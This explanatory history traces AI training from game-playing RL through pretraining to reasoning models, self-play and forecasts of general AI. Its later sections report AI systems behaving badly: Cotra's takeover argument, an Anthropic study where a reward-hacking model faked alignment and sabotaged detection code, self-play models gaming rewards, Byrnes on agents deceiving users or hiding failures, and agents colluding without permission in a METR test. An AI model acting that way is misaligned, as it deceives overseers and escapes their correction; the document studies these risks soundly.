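In mid-2020, *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (Ngo, 2020) directly addressed the debate between the two routes by contrasting two hypotheses. On the "easy paths" hypothesis, many training environments reward general intelligence, and ordinary training can reach it by steady improvement. On the "hard paths" hypothesis, such environments are rare, and in most of them learning stops at narrow skills.

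Ngo thought the "hard paths" hypothesis, that training rarely produces general intelligence without some special ingredient, was plausible. People had expected chess, Go and StarCraft to require general intelligence, but narrow systems were enough for all three. Human evolution doesn't refute the hypothesis, because only a species that became intelligent can ask the question, so our own case doesn't show how often intelligence emerges. If the hypothesis is right, someone may have to find the special ingredient, and Ngo suggested competition between agents as one candidate.

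A commenter objected that environments were not holding the field back. No one had failed at Go for lack of a simulator, agents still couldn't master the existing Atari games as a group, and GPT-3 had not gone through its full training text once. Ngo replied that environments can be the wrong ones even if agents have not finished learning from them. He asked whether researchers with 10,000 times the computing power and algorithms from ten years ahead would know what to train on.

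A second commenter thought GPT-3 had already settled that, since an environment full of human language had been enough to produce many human-like concepts, and GPT-3 just needed a better architecture. Ngo compared GPT-3 to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which also did very well at its task but arguably couldn't reason. But he accepted GPT-3 as evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought.

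The commenters were right that text was a far better environment than any built by hand. Ngo's doubt about reasoning was harder to dismiss, and labs later built special tasks to train reasoning models.

DeepMind continued to work on environments. For *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), it trained agents in XLand, its generator of multiplayer games, and kept adjusting the games so that they were neither too easy nor too hard. The agents played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. Their results on unfamiliar games were much better than the hide-and-seek result and support the claim that richer environments give more general skills. But XLand agents could not answer questions or write code, both of which GPT-3 had done a year earlier.

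*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), whose first author had led the AlphaGo project, hypothesised that intelligence and its associated abilities, including language and social intelligence, can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward, so powerful reinforcement learning agents could be a solution to general AI. *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2023) objected that a single-number reward is not a suitable basis for general intelligence, and argued for rewards with a separate number for each objective.

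A supporter of pretraining could accept Silver's hypothesis and still ignore it. Even if reward can eventually produce language, that is no reason to start without language when the internet is full of it. The practical dispute was about how much experience an agent would need, which the hypothesis doesn't specify.

### How far the change of opinion spread

In 2020 Gwern thought that DeepMind would not follow OpenAI soon. By Gwern's account, DeepMind believed in building intelligence piece by piece, with an algorithm for each function of the brain, and would scale up a piece only once it had been shown to work. This fits Ngo's recollection that the lab did little language work.

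DeepMind shifted quickly to language models, announcing Gopher in December 2021 and Chinchilla in March 2022. It also moved researchers from its game-playing projects to this work, which is better evidence of what the lab believed than an essay would be. Before working on Chinchilla, Karen Simonyan, George van den Driessche and Laurent Sifre had worked on AlphaGo Zero, and Oriol Vinyals had led AlphaStar.

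The later part of the shift is harder to interpret as a change of belief, because a lab may drop a project to catch up with a competitor without deciding that the project was wrong. In notes added to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a 2022 follow-up, Gwern attributed this part of the shift to ChatGPT, whose success led Google's chief executive to merge the company's two AI labs and set DeepMind to work on a rival, Gemini. That ended the research on Gato, a DeepMind model that played games, controlled a robot arm and held conversations.

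Most researchers outside the big labs were unconvinced. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* surveyed researchers on whether scaled-up versions of existing techniques, given any resources that could exist this century, would solve practically any important problem in language processing. A large majority of the 327 respondents said no, although the statement covered only language, not general AI. They also overestimated how many colleagues would say yes. A narrow majority still agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards general AI, so many respondents must have thought scale useful but insufficient.

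Academics made up 73% of the survey's sample, and about 5% of the researchers who qualified responded, so its results can't be taken to represent opinion in the labs. But they are consistent with Gwern's judgement that same year that scaling was "still a minority paradigm". A few organisations with a great deal of computing power moved to pretraining between 2020 and 2022, ahead of most of their field.

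### Forecasts

Irpan published three forecasts of general AI, which he defined as a system that matches or exceeds humans at 95% or more of economically valuable work. He also estimated what share of the progress would come from computing power and what share from better ideas.

| Forecast made in | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Share of progress from computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
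| 2015 | 2045 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |
| 2020 | 2035 | 2045 | 2070 | 65% |
| 2024 | 2028 | 2045 | 2070 | 80% |

The early date moved by 17 years and the middle one by five. In 2024 Irpan explained that general AI could come soon if scaling kept working, but the wait would be long if it stopped. More confidence in scaling therefore raised the chance of an early arrival without changing the middle of the range. Pretraining was only part of the reason for the 2020 change. He had also decided that his first forecast was too certain, with only five years between the 10% and 50% dates. He called the specific years a gut feeling.

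Surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked many more machine-learning researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The year by which they gave this a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The 2022 survey took place two years after GPT-3 and a few months before ChatGPT, so GPT-3 seems to have had little effect on the typical researcher's forecast. In 2022, Schulman expected AI to do most jobs better than people in "five years or so".

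ChatGPT and GPT-4 are the obvious explanation for the large shift in 2023, which followed their release, but the timing alone doesn't show whether respondents were reacting to the new models, the money they attracted, or both. Wording also affected the forecasts. When respondents to the 2023 survey were asked about the full automation of all occupations, the date was 2116. Irpan's forecasts come from one person, but they are more useful for this history because he published his reasons with the dates.

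### Does a text predictor have goals?

The safety debate about the multi-agent route had focused on which motives competition would produce. A pretrained model has no rivals and gathers no resources during training, so researchers had to ask whether it has motives at all. Irpan answered in 2020 that GPT-3 "has no notion of intent or agency".

In the September 2022 essay "Simulators", the pseudonymous writer janus proposed a different way to think about such models. Because pretraining rewards a model only for continuing text accurately, janus compared the model to a simulator that works out what comes next in any situation, including what the characters in its text do. For example, the model simulates a physicist when given the opening of an interview with one, but a different prompt can make it simulate a liar. These characters can have goals, but in janus's view it makes no more sense to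 attribute goals to the model itself than to the laws of physics.

Gwern disagreed, and thought it natural to treat the model as an agent that cares about playing roles. Gwern argued that a sufficiently accurate simulation of an agent is an agent. Google's SayCan system had already used a language model to plan how a real robot should fetch a can of Coke. Much of this dispute is about words, because janus also accepted that a simulated character can plan and deceive. The remaining question is whether the danger lies in the characters that users call up or in something that persists across all of them. "Simulators" gives some reason to expect that, with pretraining alone, the danger lies in the characters.

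However, developers were not going to stop at pretraining. In July 2022 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published "Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover". Cotra imagined a company that pretrains a model, teaches it to imitate people doing office and research work, and then uses RL to reward whatever human judges rate highly. A model that understands the judges' mistakes and biases can score slightly better by sometimes telling them what they want to hear than by always being honest, so training favours a model that works out what will be rewarded and does that. When the judges punish the lies they catch, the model also learns which lies they miss.

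During training, this model would look helpful and honest because that earns reward. Once many copies are doing research faster than people can follow, the model could get more reward, or better achieve some other goal that training happened to instil, by taking control away from humans. Ngo had earlier described an agent that behaves like a good chief executive until it has enough power to stop. Cotra reached a similar conclusion without assuming any competition between agents.

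Schulman described a small example of the first step in Cotra's argument. Human judges often prefer longer answers, so a model trained on their ratings becomes wordy unless the instructions guard against it. This shows that RL exploits the judges' biases, but not that the model understands it is doing so. The later steps require a model that knows it is in training and cares about something beyond its current answer. Training might instead produce a model with honest habits that scores slightly below the maximum. Cotra's conclusion also depended on a company racing ahead with only basic precautions.

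## Reinforcement learning on top of pretrained models, 2024 onward

OpenAI released o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024 but published little about its training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes the training of such a model in detail. An experimental version, R1-Zero, shows most clearly what RL adds to a pretrained model.

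### Training a reasoning model

DeepSeek started from a model that had only gone through pretraining, and skipped the usual fine-tuning on human-written answers. Each training step then had four parts:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, reasoning at length before each answer. The questions came from fields such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result.
2. A program scored every answer. It compared mathematical results with the known solution and ran code against tests. It also gave credit for marking off the reasoning from the answer.
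3. The training algorithm compared each answer with the others to the same question. An answer with reward r had an "advantage" of (r − m) / s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards.
4. The algorithm made answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within limits on how far one step could change the model.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.9, so the algorithm reinforces rare successes most strongly. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

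A reasoning model learns only from questions near the limit of its ability, much as a game-playing agent learns most from close games. An agent that plays against copies of itself faces stronger opponents as it improves, but a list of mathematics questions doesn't get harder, so somebody has to keep finding harder ones. Leibo and colleagues described this as the "problem problem" in 2019.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps and generated about 5.3 million answers, close to the 4.9 million games that AlphaGo Zero played. Its average score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. Both scores are well above the average human competitor's. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, though DeepSeek had given it no examples of this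 in post-training.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the main R1 model, DeepSeek fine-tuned on thousands of readable examples before RL, then fine-tuned again and ran a second round of RL for helpfulness and safety.

### What pretraining contributed

DeepSeek calls its method "pure reinforcement learning", but that describes only the training it did after pretraining. RL can only strengthen answers that the model already produces sometimes. If a model solves a problem in 5% of its tries, the chance that 64 tries contain at least one success is 1 − 0.95^64, or 96%. If it succeeds once in a million tries, the chance is about 0.006%, and a lab would need about 15,600 batches of 64, on average, to see one correct answer. A model with random parameters would do far worse. The web-page agent that Karpathy worked on at OpenAI failed for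 this reason.

*The Second Half*, a 2025 essay by Shunyu Yao, then at OpenAI, expands this into an account of the whole history. Yao wrote that "RL finally generalizes", because a single recipe could now handle software engineering, creative writing, olympiad mathematics and operating a computer by mouse and keyboard. RL researchers had worked for decades on algorithms and environments, but in Yao's view the missing part was prior knowledge, which pretraining on language supplied.

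"Generalizes" is ambiguous here. Yao's examples show that one method works in many fields if somebody builds tasks for each, but a general AI would also have to handle work for which nobody had built tasks. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, took up this harder question in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a panel hosted by Patel (2026). Millidge said that RL already generalises in practice. When Patel asked what might still prevent superintelligence by 2036, Millidge suggested, as an unlikely possibility, that models might fail to generalise, excelling at whatever people put into a benchmark or an environment but disappointing elsewhere.

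Yao's explanation implies that better pretraining should make RL work better. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found a cheap way to test this by using chess. They trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games. They then taught the models to write out possible continuations before moving, and used RL on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 for a completely correct solution and 0 for anything else. The results fitted

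R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀),

where R is the share of puzzles solved on one try, L is the loss after pretraining, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, C is the computing power spent on RL, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. Pretraining helps twice in this formula. A lower loss means a higher score at any given amount of RL, and a model that has seen more data also gains more from each tenfold increase in RL. A language model of 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern on mathematics problems.

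The best share of the training budget to give RL grew with the total budget, rising from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. Starting RL early on a weakly pretrained model brought little gain.

Shen and colleagues also found that on easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised the probability of a correct move that the model had given less than a 5% chance, and sometimes reinforced a wrong move. RL made the larger models more reliable but barely changed their chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 tries, so it did little to widen the range of puzzles they could solve.

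DeepMind's AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, reached superhuman chess without any human games, so chess is an awkward basis for concluding that RL needs human data. AlphaZero had an opponent of its own strength and a search procedure, whereas the models in this study were given fixed puzzles with all-or-nothing scores. The study is good evidence about the training method that language-model labs use, but it leaves open whether another method could work without pretraining.

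### Learning beyond human text

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard RL textbook, say they think AI must eventually learn from its own experience as well as from human text. They accept that the field had a good reason to drop the RL of the game-playing years, because those agents never got from closed problems with exact scores to open-ended ones, while human text covered a huge variety of tasks. But the field also lost an agent's ability to discover things for itself. They imagine an agent trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago, which might explain a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago, which would use Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by testing their ideas against the world.

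They also argue that labs have used up, or soon will, most of the text that can improve a strong model. They propose agents that would instead learn from a continuous stream of experience lasting months or years. Rewards would come from measured consequences, such as a student's exam results, because human raters who judge advice in advance cannot reward a strategy whose merit they don't see.

The best example in David Silver and Richard Sutton's "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025) is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work and generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The paper also cites DeepSeek. Both systems started from human data, so they support the prediction that data from experience will eventually far exceed human data, but not the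 stronger idea that a system can do without human data. AlphaProof could also get immediate feedback from the proof checker as often as needed, whereas a system learning from students' exam results would wait months for them and could not repeat the trial with the same student.

Two companies are now pursuing the idea. Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence, which Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, describes in *Ineffable Intelligence* as building a "superlearner" that does not rely on human data. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, has also invested. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, put the company's value at $5 billion and reported that it plans to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Sutton co-founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, a former student. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start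 It Again*, they consider synthetic data "a big mistake" and think the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep learning after its release. DeepMind's game-playing systems learned entirely in simulators, so Silver and Sutton may be taking rather different approaches. The funding so far is stronger evidence of investors' interest than of success.

The purest test of learning without human data is a much smaller project, *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), which trained two networks together from random parameters. A generator writes short computer programs, and a learner practises predicting the bytes that those programs print. The researchers rewarded the generator for programs that push the learner further in the direction in which it has already been improving. They had first considered rewarding output that was hard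 to predict, but random bytes meet that standard and contain nothing to learn. Because one learning network sets the other's next task, this is an autocurriculum, though the two do not compete.

The learner became steadily better at predicting English text, images, speech and music, although it had trained on none of them. A learner fed with randomly chosen programs improved much more slowly. The random search found no program for the Fibonacci numbers in 164 million attempts, and the trained generator had found one by round 512. To explain the improvement, Cowsik and colleagues split the data term in DeepMind's Chinchilla formula in two:

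L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ.

D_u is the amount of universal structure in the training data, meaning patterns such as copying and recursion that turn up everywhere. D_c is the amount of information about a particular world, such as the name of France's capital. Self-play can increase only D_u, so Cowsik and colleagues do not present their method as a replacement for natural data. Their models also had fewer than 25 million parameters, about one seven-thousandth as many as GPT-3. The experiment shows that computing power can replace some of what models learn from text, but it is not known how much it can replace in models large enough to be useful.

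### A narrower role for competition

In 2018 Sutskever speculated that a society of competing agents might lead all the way to general AI. By November 2025 he no longer expected that. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that contests between agents, at least in their old form, were "too narrow" because they develop only negotiation, conflict, strategy and certain social skills. He thought the idea was now being used in other forms, such as debates between models, or a judge model with an incentive to find mistakes. He also suggested that competing on one problem would give agents a reason to try different approaches, which might add the variety that pretrained models lack because they all learn from much the same data.

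In the same interview, Sutskever described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling that was giving way to a new age of research, so his remarks did not show a conversion to pretraining (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). A few days later, he clarified that scaling would continue to bring improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

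The results in *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) fit his description of self-play fairly well. The researchers trained a language model with 4 billion parameters by self-play on noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi. They then tested it on seven benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge, including AIME and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

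| How the model worked | Average of seven tests | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60.7% → 62.8% | 36.7% → 33.3% | 39.4% → 34.9% |
| In a debate between models | 72.5% → 76.0% | 40.0% → 46.7% | 37.9% → 45.5% |
| In a cooperating team | 79.1% → 82.2% | 56.7% → 66.7% | 47.5% → 50.0% |

Self-play helped most when the model had to work with others. When the model worked alone, about 85% of the net gain came from a single test of algebra word problems, and scores on both of the hardest tests fell slightly. AIME has only 30 problems, so even the ten-point rise in the bottom row is equivalent to solving three more problems. Self-play transferred better here than it did for OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, but these results hardly make it a route to general AI.

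Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the opponent has to learn. A version trained on noughts and crosses against a fixed expert scored higher at that game than the self-play version (88 to 75 on their scale, moving first) but lower at Connect Four, which neither had practised (20 to 31). This supports the old argument for training against an opponent that improves with the learner.

Sutskever's objection is weaker against games that exercise the skill developers want. In a mathematics game, for example, one player can set problems for the other to solve. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had a model with 3 billion parameters play both sides, writing increasingly hard instructions and then following them. The trained model beat the original in 40.6% of comparisons, while a model trained by RL on a ready-made set of instructions beat it in 40.9%.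 The original would win a third of comparisons against itself and lose or draw the rest. The method still involved human influence, since a separate model trained to predict preferences scored the answers.

A persistent weakness of these games is that models can earn rewards in unintended ways. In some of Kuba and colleagues' runs, the solver learned that it could score highly by answering almost everything with Python code. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, found that existing methods of this kind stop improving during long training runs. They attribute this to the problem-setter, which learns to write needlessly complicated problems that earn a reward without helping the solver. They therefore add a third role for the model, a guide that scores problems for relevance and naturalness. Go needs no such guide because its rules ensure that every game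 is valid. *SPADE* (2026) also attributes the difficulty of extending self-play to language models partly to rare rewards and the open-endedness of language.

Competition has returned as a training method in experiments, mostly on small models. Labs also used large teams of agents for mathematics and software in 2026, but those agents were already trained, so the teams were not a training method.

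### Forecasts after reasoning models

The heads of the labs predicted much earlier dates for general AI after reasoning models arrived. In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build general AI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought that AI might surpass almost all people at almost everything within two or three years. Only two months later, the AAAI survey reported widespread doubts about scaling up current approaches.

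Forecasters remained far apart in 2026. "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026), from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, reported that all its contributors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (June 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming such AI arrives this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record in forecasting contests, said 2047.

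The panel answered in April and May, about half a year before the AI Futures Project's update, and the date of its milestone depends on the slowest occupation. Neither difference seems enough to explain a gap of two decades. A more likely explanation is disagreement over whether AI speeds up its own development. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already accelerating research at one lab. On Patel's panel, Schulman, now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, argued for caution. He said that a model that writes far more code than a person does not make a researcher 100 times as productive, because the work gets stuck wherever the model's judgement is weak. Both sides take RL on pretrained models as the starting point, so they no longer dispute which of the two methods will win.

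### Reward hacking returns

Heavy use of RL made reward hacking a practical problem again. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models to score reasoning tasks because models learn to exploit them in long training runs. For the same reason, its second round of RL used scores based on human preferences only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. Programmatic checks are harder to exploit, but a model can still find ways to make tests appear to pass.

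Anthropic studied a risk of RL on pretrained models in "Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL" (November 2025). Its researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by RL on real tasks where they knew it could cheat. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways that had not been rewarded, including pretending to share its developers' aims. When asked to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When the researchers instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

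The experiment supports part of Cotra's 2022 argument, which required a model to go from exploiting a flawed score to pursuing wider aims. However, the researchers had made cheating easy to learn, and the fact that a change of wording worked suggests that the model had learned an idea of what sort of character it was, more than a settled plan. Other groups are trying to replace such interpretations with measurements. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal method for identifying which training pressures make an unwanted trait more common.

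An agent that learns mainly from experience would make the problem harder. Silver and Sutton propose that a neural network compute the reward from measured signals, such as heart rate and sleep for a fitness goal, and adapt it to the user's feedback, so that a little human guidance can correct mistakes. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in "'The Era of Experience' has an unsolved technical alignment problem" (April 2025) that an agent seeking good feedback can earn it by being useful, but also by deceiving or pressuring the user, or by taking control of whatever records the feedback. Correction works only while the user can still notice the problem and the agent cannot prevent the change. Byrnes's argument also applies if Silver and Sutton answer that developers will catch small failures early, because an agent able to foresee this would have a reason to hide them.

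Concern about interactions between agents has moved from training to deployment. In "Multi-agent safety" (2020), Ngo asked what motives agents would acquire by competing as they learned. In "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" (2025), Hammond and colleagues ask what happens when finished systems, perhaps built by different companies, interact after deployment. They describe how agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, agents with different goals can come into conflict, and agents can collude against the wishes of the people responsible for them. These failures can occur even if the agents never trained together, and testing each agent alone may not reveal them. In August 2026 the evaluator METR reported that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another during a test had communicated and acted together without permission.
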